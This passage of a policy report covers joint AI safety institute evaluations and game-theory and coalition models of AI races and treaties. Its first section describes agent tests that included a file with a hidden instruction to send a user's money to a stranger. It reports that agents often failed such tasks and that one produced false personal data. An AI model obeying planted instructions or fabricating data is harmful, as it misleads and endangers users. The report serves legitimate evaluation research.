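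The members have published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 in November 2024. A larger group tested models in several languages in February 2025. The third test, in July 2025, was the most ambitious because it covered agents that could use tools such as email and file search. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine members took part. The United States did not, though the testers used software its institute had written.

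Half of the third exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information. The testers had two models act as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the malicious request or did the harmless task safely. The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%. The best results in the earlier exercise, which tested ordinary conversation, had reached about 99%.

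These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. The simulated tools also gave some agents a clue that the situation was not real. One agent produced false personal data while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

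The testers were more interested in how to test agents than in these scores, and grading was a weak point. Humans and two other models each graded every run. The better model disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient. For instance, they wrongly classified a request that an agent move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

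The human graders also disagreed with each other at times. One saw harm in a run where another saw none, and some were quicker than others to mark a case as impossible to judge. They disagreed, for example, about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A single country's institute did most of the grading in each language, so an apparent gap in safety between Korean and French may partly come from differences in how Korean and French graders judge. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone on its own software, so this half of the exercise cannot show whether two institutes working separately would have got the same score.

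The other half measured hacking ability. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models 119 exercises from two public collections, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the tools made no significant difference. The choice of collection mattered most, and both models did far better on one than on the other. Results also varied between attempts, so two institutes that each tried every exercise once could easily have reported different results. On the easier collection, one model had mixed results on 57% of the exercises, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the second model had mixed results on 49%.

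A government that wanted to write a danger threshold into an agreement would have to specify the test, the settings, the number of attempts and the graders. Otherwise, each side could choose the version that its own models passed. The network has started this work with its first guidance for outside evaluators, completed in 2026, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full ability and keeping records. The guidance builds on NIST's, so the American agency still has influence even though the US government skipped the last joint test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examined the institutes' roles in all three joint tests, found no published joint test after the third.

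## Game models of states racing to build AI

Nobody has yet seen how the United States or China would respond to a demanding limit on AI that offered something in return. Game theorists study the question by assuming what each side wants and believes, then working out what it would do. Their answers differ a lot, mostly because a few of their assumptions differ.

### One race, two possible games

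In a simple model, two states, A and B, could each build superintelligence. Being first is worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. Each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or to pause, where pausing means going slowly enough to be safe. If both pause, each has an even chance of being first, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival is certain to win, but there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by C. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is still 15%.

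These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. They simplify the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), who chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff | If C = 1 | If C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Race | Pause | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Pause | Race | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.75 |
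| Race | Race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.325 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. If C is 1, A does better by racing whatever B does. When B pauses, A gets 0.70 by racing and 0.5 by pausing; when B races, A gets 0.275 by racing and −0.15 by pausing. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 0.275, although each would get 0.5 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the fishing quota.

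If C is 5, racing against a pausing rival gives a payoff of only 0.10, compared with 0.5 for mutual pausing, so a state that expects its rival to pause will pause too. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race, because −0.325 is better than −0.75. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, which makes this an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Pausing becomes the better response to a pausing rival when C exceeds about 2.3, where 0.85 − 0.15C equals 0.5, meaning the catastrophe has to be a bit more than twice as bad as winning is good.

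Above that value, the worse the catastrophe, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will pause. If C is 3, pausing is the better choice only if the state puts the chance of its rival pausing above about 81%. That threshold falls to 52% if C is 5 and to 27% if C is 10.

Some developers describe themselves as being in an assurance game. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recount. (Neither answer cost anything to give.)

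### Capability, safety and enmity

Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, each team gets a random level of capability between zero and some maximum. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety. A team with capability 1.5 that chooses safety 0.6 scores 0.9. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level alone determines the chance of disaster. If the winner chose safety 0.6, it succeeds 60% of the time and causes a disaster 40% of the time.

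Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value a team places on a rival's success depends on enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. The second team would then have about a 30% chance of a success worth 1, for an expected value of about 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is also an expected value of 0.3. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake, and the leader can stay at 0.6. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than 0.2 without giving the second team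 a reason to overtake. A closer race is therefore more dangerous, even if both teams are very capable.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to three cases. The percentages mean little in themselves, but the comparisons are informative.

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
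| Five teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more enmity between them. A higher maximum capability makes the race safer, because skimping on safety then has less effect on who wins.

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When all teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams that are level will also take big risks. Public knowledge is therefore worse in the first case, but it is better in the last case because teams with less enmity and less capability gain more from learning that they are far apart.

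In the model, the race is safest when teams do not know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. It would be difficult to say the same of frontier developers now.

The model also assumes that, at full enmity, a disaster is no worse than losing the race. This is a limitation, because a government that thinks AI could kill its whole population would presumably consider the disaster worse.

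### Adding luck

The team with the top score always wins that race, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces the teams with two states and adds luck. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference in scores and m is what the paper calls decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning if m is 6 and more than 99% if m is 50.

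Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy helps. In the paper's main example, which has high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. The earlier warning about information therefore applies to races that a slight lead can decide. If research still depends largely on luck, states are safer knowing how their capabilities compare.

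Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three historical examples. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real numbers secret. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public and showed that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. Early in the Second World War, physicists were still publishing openly, and estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons. As the estimates narrowed, the United States put far more money into building a bomb and proportionately less into safety.

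The examples fit the model, but the people who built it chose them, roughly one for each combination of conditions. The space race is a particularly awkward example because a failed satellite launch threatened nobody in the other country.

A wide gap between rivals doesn't always calm a race. According to its abstract, *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a technology before learning to reduce its risks. It finds that a laggard holds back until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of that work, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

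A leader might also offer the laggard benefits for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something by leaving.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues let the catastrophe be much worse than losing, as in the two-state example, and keep an element of luck. They then ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. The answer depends on the cost of catastrophe, the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, and how far luck can overturn a lead. They sort the possibilities into four "worlds":

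- **Preemption**: both states race, and that is the only equilibrium.
- **Trust**: both pausing and both racing are equilibria, as in an assurance game.
- **Safe Harmony**: both pause, and neither needs to trust the other.
- **Subversion**: the leader pauses and the laggard races.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays a small part, the formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is higher. With twice as much luck, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Subversion requires a leader so far ahead that it will probably win even while pausing. For example, if the lead is 0.2 and racing is worth an extra 0.15, the leader pauses and the laggard races when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

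Safe Harmony doesn't exist in the simpler example, where a state that pauses while its rival races is sure to lose. That state faces the 15% risk whether it pauses or races, so it may as well race. If luck gives the slower state some chance of winning, its caution lowers the risk for everyone. If the catastrophe is bad enough, this reduction in risk is reason to pause even when the rival races.

This result shows that racing is not always the self-interested choice, which usefully corrects the claim that it must be. It shows less about an actual moratorium, because one state always wins in these formulas. Even when both states pause, the winner gets the full prize with no risk and no penalty for delay, so a pause in the model is closer to careful development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues describe the luck term as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but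 it only affects which state gets there first.

Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to be careful with the paper's other claim, that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. The government actions the paper cites all date from 2023 and 2024, before the American refusal in Paris.

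### The "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that making the catastrophe worse does not deter the race. In the model, two states are close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive work), and each must decide whether to deploy it first.

Suppose deploying costs 10, the system has an 80% probability of being safe, and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. If the prize is worth 20, the state that deploys first can expect to gain 16 from the prize, lose 20 from the risk of catastrophe, and spend 10, for a total of −14. The follower gets no prize and bears the same risk, so it can expect −20. Deploying is therefore better than following, although it makes a loss. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both states, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

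With these numbers, a state prefers deploying to following if the prize exceeds 12.5, but it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 262.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss.

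The problem gets worse if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. If a state believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, then deploying first seems to reduce the risk to the world. In the example, that belief alone brings the lower limit down to zero. The people most afraid of a catastrophe could then be the most eager to deploy first.

But the cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy. A state that expects to lose 14 by deploying does better to wait if its rival will wait too, since it then loses nothing by waiting. Tan acknowledges this assumption, calling the rival's acceleration "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Roussel and colleagues treat the rival's choice as open, which is the main reason large losses can produce restraint in their model. The two papers are best read as describing different moments.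 Tan's applies when a government is convinced that its rival is about to deploy, and the size of the danger probably no longer affects its decision.

Tan also concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, and proposes changing the payoffs. One way is to share the prize: in the example, guaranteeing the follower 40% of it would be enough to stop premature deployment. Another is to make a developer put up a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Full deterrence would require a deposit of twice one state's loss from a catastrophe. Nobody could post that much if the catastrophe were global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still help. Both schemes need someone with the power to collect, and rival states have no such enforcer.

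### Slowing down while watching each other

The players in these models mostly decide once, whereas real developers can slow down, see what a rival does, and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets players adjust in this way. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace below that maximum. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. Once it does, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and its likelihood rises or stays the same as the gap grows.

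The two main patterns of behaviour are racing and pacing. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, when the firms are level with each other and with safety, they advance together as fast as safety improves. A firm that is somewhat ahead may wait for its rival to catch up.

Which of these can last depends on the danger of getting ahead of safety. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 when it goes at full speed, and that a rival at full speed reduces that growth by 1. Safety advances at half the maximum speed. If both firms slow to that pace, each gives up 0.5 of growth. A firm that slows alone gives up 1. With a constant rate of danger, those two numbers are the boundaries between three regions:

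- Below 0.5, slowing isn't worth it even if both firms do it. Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between 0.5 and 1, slowing pays if both do it but not if one does it alone. Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, a firm gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that always races. Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The middle region is again an assurance game, but played over time. If safety research speeds up to 0.9 of the maximum, the region's boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up less by keeping pace with it. This is an argument for funding safety research even if no one acts out of goodwill. However, the model takes the pace of safety research as given, so no player can choose to fund it.

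A late start can also ruin the arrangement. If AI is already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up means years of danger and lost profit, and the firms race on even under the strategies that would otherwise have them pacing. (This result is easy to miss, and it matters a good deal for anyone who thinks the gap is already wide.)

### Whether it helps to see the rival

Pacing works partly because each firm can see whether the other has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's newest model stays hidden for a while before release. During this delay, a firm that cheats can speed up unnoticed and build a lead that its rival can't undo. In the low-danger region, joint pacing fails however short the delay is. In the high-danger region, it can last despite any delay. Between the two regions, if the danger never rises above the upper boundary, pacing lasts only when the delay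 is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, raising the danger from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest delay at which pacing can last about seven times as long.

They conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators working inside the company. This seems to contradict the older finding that knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because players who choose their safety level only once can use this knowledge only to judge how much risk they need to take, while players who choose repeatedly can use it to respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves.

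More visibility is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop can't start again, and each learns of the other's stop only after a random delay. If firms learn too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If they learn instantly, both stop by a definite point.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when each firm suspects the other may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In the moderate case, somewhat faster news about the other firm can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Even faster news removes this problem. A partial monitoring system might therefore do harm that a good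 one would not, though this result is delicate and may not hold outside the model.

### Warnings that speed up a rival

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model faces a related problem, because warning others also shows competitors what it can build. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Mythos had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and gave defenders a chance to fix them. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

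*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish a warning, which would help defenders. The warning contains no technical details, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival can infer that the laboratory may be ahead and speed up. An advanced laboratory loses more when a rival speeds up, so it stays silent more often.

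In Ding's worked example, a moderate reward for reporting leads 18% of advanced laboratories and 28% of others to publish the dangers they find. The rival speeds up after 61% of these warnings. The chance of an accident still falls slightly, by 0.024 percentage points, because the fixes reduce the risk more than the extra racing increases it. With a larger reward, more laboratories publish, but the rival speeds up after every warning and the chance of an accident rises by 0.077 percentage points.

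If a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would also hurt it, its warnings always reduce the risk, because it would not otherwise accept a faster rival. With publicity or subsidies, a laboratory may warn for the reward instead, so its warnings are less certain to reduce the risk. Adding a confidential channel to defenders works much better than increasing the reward. In the example, it cuts the rate at which the rival responds to a public warning from 61% to 8% and makes the fall in accident risk more than six times as large.

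News of the leader's progress spurs a rival that thinks it can still win the race, but would discourage one that thinks it can't catch up. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, so the case illustrates the model but doesn't confirm it.

The result is about laboratories, but it bears on the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. Ding's confidential channel works because the rival can't see it, whereas a warning between the two governments goes to the rival. A state with a secret lead might therefore not disclose dangers it has found in its own unreleased models.

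### The models side by side

| Model | Who plays, and what they choose | How bad a catastrophe is | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams; one choice of safety level | Never worse than a rival's win at full enmity | Close and hostile races are dangerous, and information can make them worse |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states; one choice of safety level | The same | Public information is safer than private unless small leads are decisive |
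| Roussel and colleagues | Two states; race or pause, once | Can be far worse than losing | A high enough cost makes pausing self-interested |
| Tan | Two states; when to deploy | Any size, shared equally | The cost cancels out, so fear of it does not deter |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Two firms; when to stop for good | Ends both firms' profits | Stopping needs fast news and trust |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Two firms; speed at every moment | Ends both firms' profits | Moderate danger allows racing or pacing; hidden progress favours racing |
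| Ding | Two laboratories; one may warn, the other may speed up | Costs both laboratories | Warnings can provoke a rival, and rewards for them should be limited |

### How well the shared assumptions hold

These models all treat a state or company as a single actor with stable goals. Roussel and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, and give the American four-year presidential cycle as an example of how short-term politics can override a country's long-term interest. American policy changed between the Seoul and Paris summits along with the president, so a rival deciding whether to trust an American pause has to consider who will be in office while the pause is supposed to hold.

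Also, companies rather than governments choose how fast to train models, and the leading American companies are racing each other as well as China. A US government that wanted to pause would have to restrain several of them at once. Models of firms, in turn, leave out losses that should matter to states. Fudenberg and Koh tentatively suggest that such models could be applied to states, but the firms in their model lose only profits in a disaster, while a state should also care about the deaths. They note that counting losses to society would make pacing easier to sustain.

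The results depend heavily on the size of the prize. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost at which equal states can sustain a mutual pause, from about 1.6 to 0.8. In Tan's model, an equal split removes the suicide region. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders, so being first has not been decisive so far, but it might become so if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Leaders' beliefs about the prize drive the race, whatever its actual size. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and a government that agrees with him will act as if the winner takes everything.

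The assumption that both sides agree about the risk may be the weakest. In the two-state example, suppose A puts the loss from a catastrophe at 1 and B puts it at 5. A races whatever B does. B would gladly pause if A did, but it knows that A will race, so it races too. One state that doubts the danger is enough to cause a race that the other would much rather avoid. If Trump really believes that existential danger is a hoax, the most promising results in these models don't describe the present situation, because they depend on both sides fearing the same thing.

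Most of the models have only two players. This is more defensible for frontier AI than for most international problems, since so much of the talent and computing power is in the United States and China. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raised the risk from zero to 60% when nobody knew any team's capability. Fudenberg and Koh find that a larger number of firms can still stop in time if everyone sees everything as it happens, but that condition is hard for a large group to meet. In a two-player model, a pact also has no outsiders. If there is a third state, two that have agreed to slow down must consider whether it will use the time to catch up. Economists usually study this question with models of coalitions.

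## Models of an agreement that some states refuse to join

Economists who study coalitions ask which states would join a voluntary agreement and which would stay in it. They call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Most of this work concerns environmental treaties, and its early results were discouraging. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such treaties can improve little on having no agreement when many countries share a resource.

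### Ten states, four members

Suppose ten equal states can each restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 10 units of value, but every state, including that one, gains 3 units from the added safety. A state that acts alone ends up 7 units worse off. If all ten act, each loses 10 and gains 30, ending up 20 units better off. The example uses the linear model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

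Suppose some of the ten states form a treaty and decide together what its members will do. With three members, each would lose 10 and gain 9 worth of safety, so they would do better to abandon the effort. With four members, each loses 10 and gains 12, for a net gain of 2. The six states outside the treaty also gain 12, and they lose nothing.

A treaty with four members is stable. If a member leaves, the other three abandon the treaty, and the leaver's gain falls from 2 to 0. If an outsider joins, its gain falls from 12 to 5, because it loses 10 by joining and everyone's safety rises by only 3. A treaty of five would not last, since any member could leave and get 12 instead of 5 while the other four kept the treaty going.

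A threat to abandon the treaty if any state leaves is believable only if the remaining members would be better off without it, which in this example is true only when three or fewer are left. Suppose all ten states agree to end the treaty if any of them leaves. If they kept to that agreement, each state would gain 20 by staying and 0 by leaving. But if one left, the other nine would still gain 17 each by continuing, so they would renegotiate, and the state thinking of leaving knows that.

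The same reasoning leads to Barrett's result that cooperation tends to be weakest where it is most needed. The table keeps the cost at 10 and varies the benefit that each state's restraint brings to every state.

| Worth of one state's restraint to each state | Stable membership | Total gain from the stable treaty | Total gain if all ten join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
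| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

When restraint is very valuable, two states will keep restraining themselves even if the other eight do not, so the eight can safely leave it to them. The treaty does more total good here than in the other rows, but only a fifth of what is possible.

Two states alone can always sustain full cooperation in this model, because if either leaves, the other stops too. Three states may fail to. This suggests that AI should be easier to coordinate than climate change, at least for now, because two countries do most frontier development, while nearly every country emits greenhouse gases. However, Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, ranks governing transformative AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons, using an index that Dasdan calls heuristic.

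Barrett also argues, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, that getting states to join is harder than getting members to comply. A member can gain no more by breaking a treaty than by leaving it, so a penalty large enough to prevent leaving will also prevent cheating. That holds only if the other members can see the breach. A secret training run may be more tempting than leaving openly, because other states can't respond to a breach they don't know about.

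### When one holdout can cause the harm

In the ten-state example, each state's restraint adds the same amount of safety. That isn't true for the worst feared outcomes of AI. If a single developer could lose control of a superintelligence, restraint by all the others would do little good.

Suppose every state gets 30 if all ten restrain their developers and nothing if even one does not. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. The usual example is eradicating a disease, which can spread again from the last country that has it. If nine states restrain their developers, the tenth would save 10 by refusing but lose 30, so it would rather join than free ride. The game is therefore an assurance game with ten players.

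*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses similar reasoning to conclude that a treaty would be unlikely to need enforcement if states are rational and the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, had argued in TIME that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

As in the two-state race, one state that doubts the danger is enough to prevent universal restraint. If it values universal restraint at 5 instead of 30, it won't give up 10 for it, and the other nine each miss out on a net gain of 20. They would willingly pay the doubter a little over 5 to join, but since its agreement is worth 180 to them, it could ask for far more. Even a state that fears the harm might pretend to doubt it to get paid.

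The real problem probably lies somewhere between these two cases. If ten unrestrained developers each have an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 89%. Restraining one developer lowers it to 87%, and restraining four lowers it to 74%. Restraining the last one lowers it from 20% to zero. Each additional developer restrained reduces the risk by more than the one before, so an agreement that starts with only a few members would add little safety at first.

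Unlike these developers, states are not all equally dangerous. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next developer might reach the same point in a couple of years. The figures are rough, but the reasoning is sound. A treaty that every state except the United States and China had joined would gain almost no time, while a treaty between only those two would gain more than one between any other pair.

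### Harms that stay within a market

Many harms from AI mostly affect the country where people use the product. Suppose a rule against discriminatory hiring software costs a state 10, gives its own people protection worth 15, and does nothing for anyone abroad. Each state gains 5 by adopting the rule, whatever the others do. If four adopt it and six don't, the four still get the full benefit.

A holdout can still do harm by attracting companies. If a state that regulates alone loses another 7 when companies leave, it ends up 2 worse off and may drop a rule it wanted. A partial agreement greatly reduces this problem, because a company gains little by leaving one member for another. The members can also apply the rule to whatever is sold in their countries, wherever the seller is based, so moving abroad does not help a company escape it.

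A group of willing states can set useful standards for hiring software, medical devices or chatbots for children without waiting for other states to join. Their success would not be evidence that the same group could control frontier AI.

### Penalties and clubs

In the ten-state example, a state is better off by 7 if it stays out, because it would lose 10 and gain 3 from its own restraint. A penalty of 7 on every outsider removes this advantage. If the other nine states join, an outsider gets 27 minus the penalty, or 20, the same as a member. If a state joins whenever joining leaves it no worse off, as Barrett assumes, all ten will join. A slightly larger penalty makes joining strictly better.

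No world government can collect the penalty, so the members have to impose it themselves. Suppose each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 1, and staying out saves the outsider 7. It will stay out if there are four members, because it loses only 4, but join if there are eight, because it would lose 8. Treaties with four members and with ten are both stable, and the difficulty is getting from four to ten.

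A minimum participation clause can solve this. If the treaty takes effect only once eight states have joined, a state never loses by joining:

| Other states that have joined | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 14 | 0 |
| 8 | 17 | 16 |
| 9 | 20 | 18 |

A minimum participation clause, which delays a treaty until enough states have joined, may keep it from ever taking effect, and one has so far kept the Council of Europe's AI convention out of force. For frontier AI, a clause that required both the United States and China to join would protect each from being bound without the other, but it would also let either one block the treaty.

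The example leaves out what sanctions cost the members. Each member gains 3 when another state joins, so it may not keep up trade restrictions that cost it more than that. For this reason, Barrett points out, large penalties are usually less credible than small ones. They can be credible when business would otherwise move to the outsiders, because members then have their own reason to keep outsiders' products out. That helped make the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol credible. The same might be true of AI if developers in a holdout state were winning customers from companies that had slowed down.

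Sanctions can also be unfair, for instance to a poor country that never wanted the limit, and they may break trade rules. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack legitimacy as well as credibility.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a simpler penalty, a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A club is a voluntary group whose members share the cost of something useful and can, at little cost to themselves, exclude or penalise those who don't pay. Each member of the climate club would keep a minimum price on carbon emissions. Small tariffs usually benefit the country that imposes them by pushing down the price of its imports, so members would have less reason to avoid imposing them.

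Nordhaus simulated whether 15 regions, including the United States, China and the EU, would join a climate club. None joined without a tariff on nonmembers. In one example, with a carbon price of $25 a ton and all other rich countries in the club, the United States lost $8.2 billion a year by joining if there was no tariff, but gained $44.1 billion a year by joining if the tariff was 4%. At a carbon price of $50, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all the possible benefit. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not get every region to join. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average global carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff.

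That last result is the most useful for AI. A modest requirement, such as reporting incidents, might need only a small penalty. A state would give up far more by accepting a limit that could keep it from leading in AI, and a 10% tariff won't persuade a state that thinks the winner will rule the world. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate and that governments change trade law to permit the tariffs. The United States and China would surely retaliate against each other, as they have in their tariff disputes.

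Several proposals adapt the club model to AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one, by Trager and others, in which states that enforce safety standards are certified and must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. These restrictions would work best on commercial products and less well on models with downloadable weights, which customs officers can't stop at a border.

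Another way to attract members is to share AI resources with them. This appeals most to states without leading AI developers. Their participation matters least to a limit on frontier AI today, but it could matter more as the technology spreads.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a club for companies instead of states. A matchmaker would help laboratories share computing power and data, charge them a fee for each deal, spend the money on safety research and exclude laboratories that cheated. Sharing also speeds up AI development, so the scheme reduces danger only if the research funded by the fees improves safety enough to make up for the extra speed. Kapelko shows that the scheme can backfire if that research also makes models more powerful.

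### Paying states to join

Barrett concludes that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain. Each state would rather leave both restraint and the payments for it to others. In the ten-state example, a fifth state loses 7 by joining, while the four existing members gain 3 each, or 12 in all. They could pay the newcomer 7 and keep 5 between them. Each payer's total payoff would then be 3.25. But a payer that left would get 12, because the other three and the newcomer would still form a worthwhile treaty of four. Payments can still make a penalty fairer by covering the costs of poorer members.

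Nordhaus adds that payments can lead to endless bargaining. If three states split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third 80. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal. The payments may also be large. For climate clubs, *Side payments* estimates the total at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Payments look more promising when one identifiable state is blocking the agreement and few others need to pay. In a race between two states, the leader may be the one blocking it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning could plausibly prefer a treaty, depending on how it values victory and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. If the leader still prefers to race, the laggard could offer concessions. In the present race, China would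 be offering them to make a pause worthwhile for the United States.

### Withholding chips

Like a tariff, cutting off a holdout's supply of advanced chips gives it a reason to comply, but it also makes the holdout less able to do what the agreement forbids. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that stayed out would lose access to the most advanced AI chips. Existing American export controls already rely on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the chips or what is needed to make them. Few countries need to coordinate, but each loses sales and any one of them could weaken the embargo.

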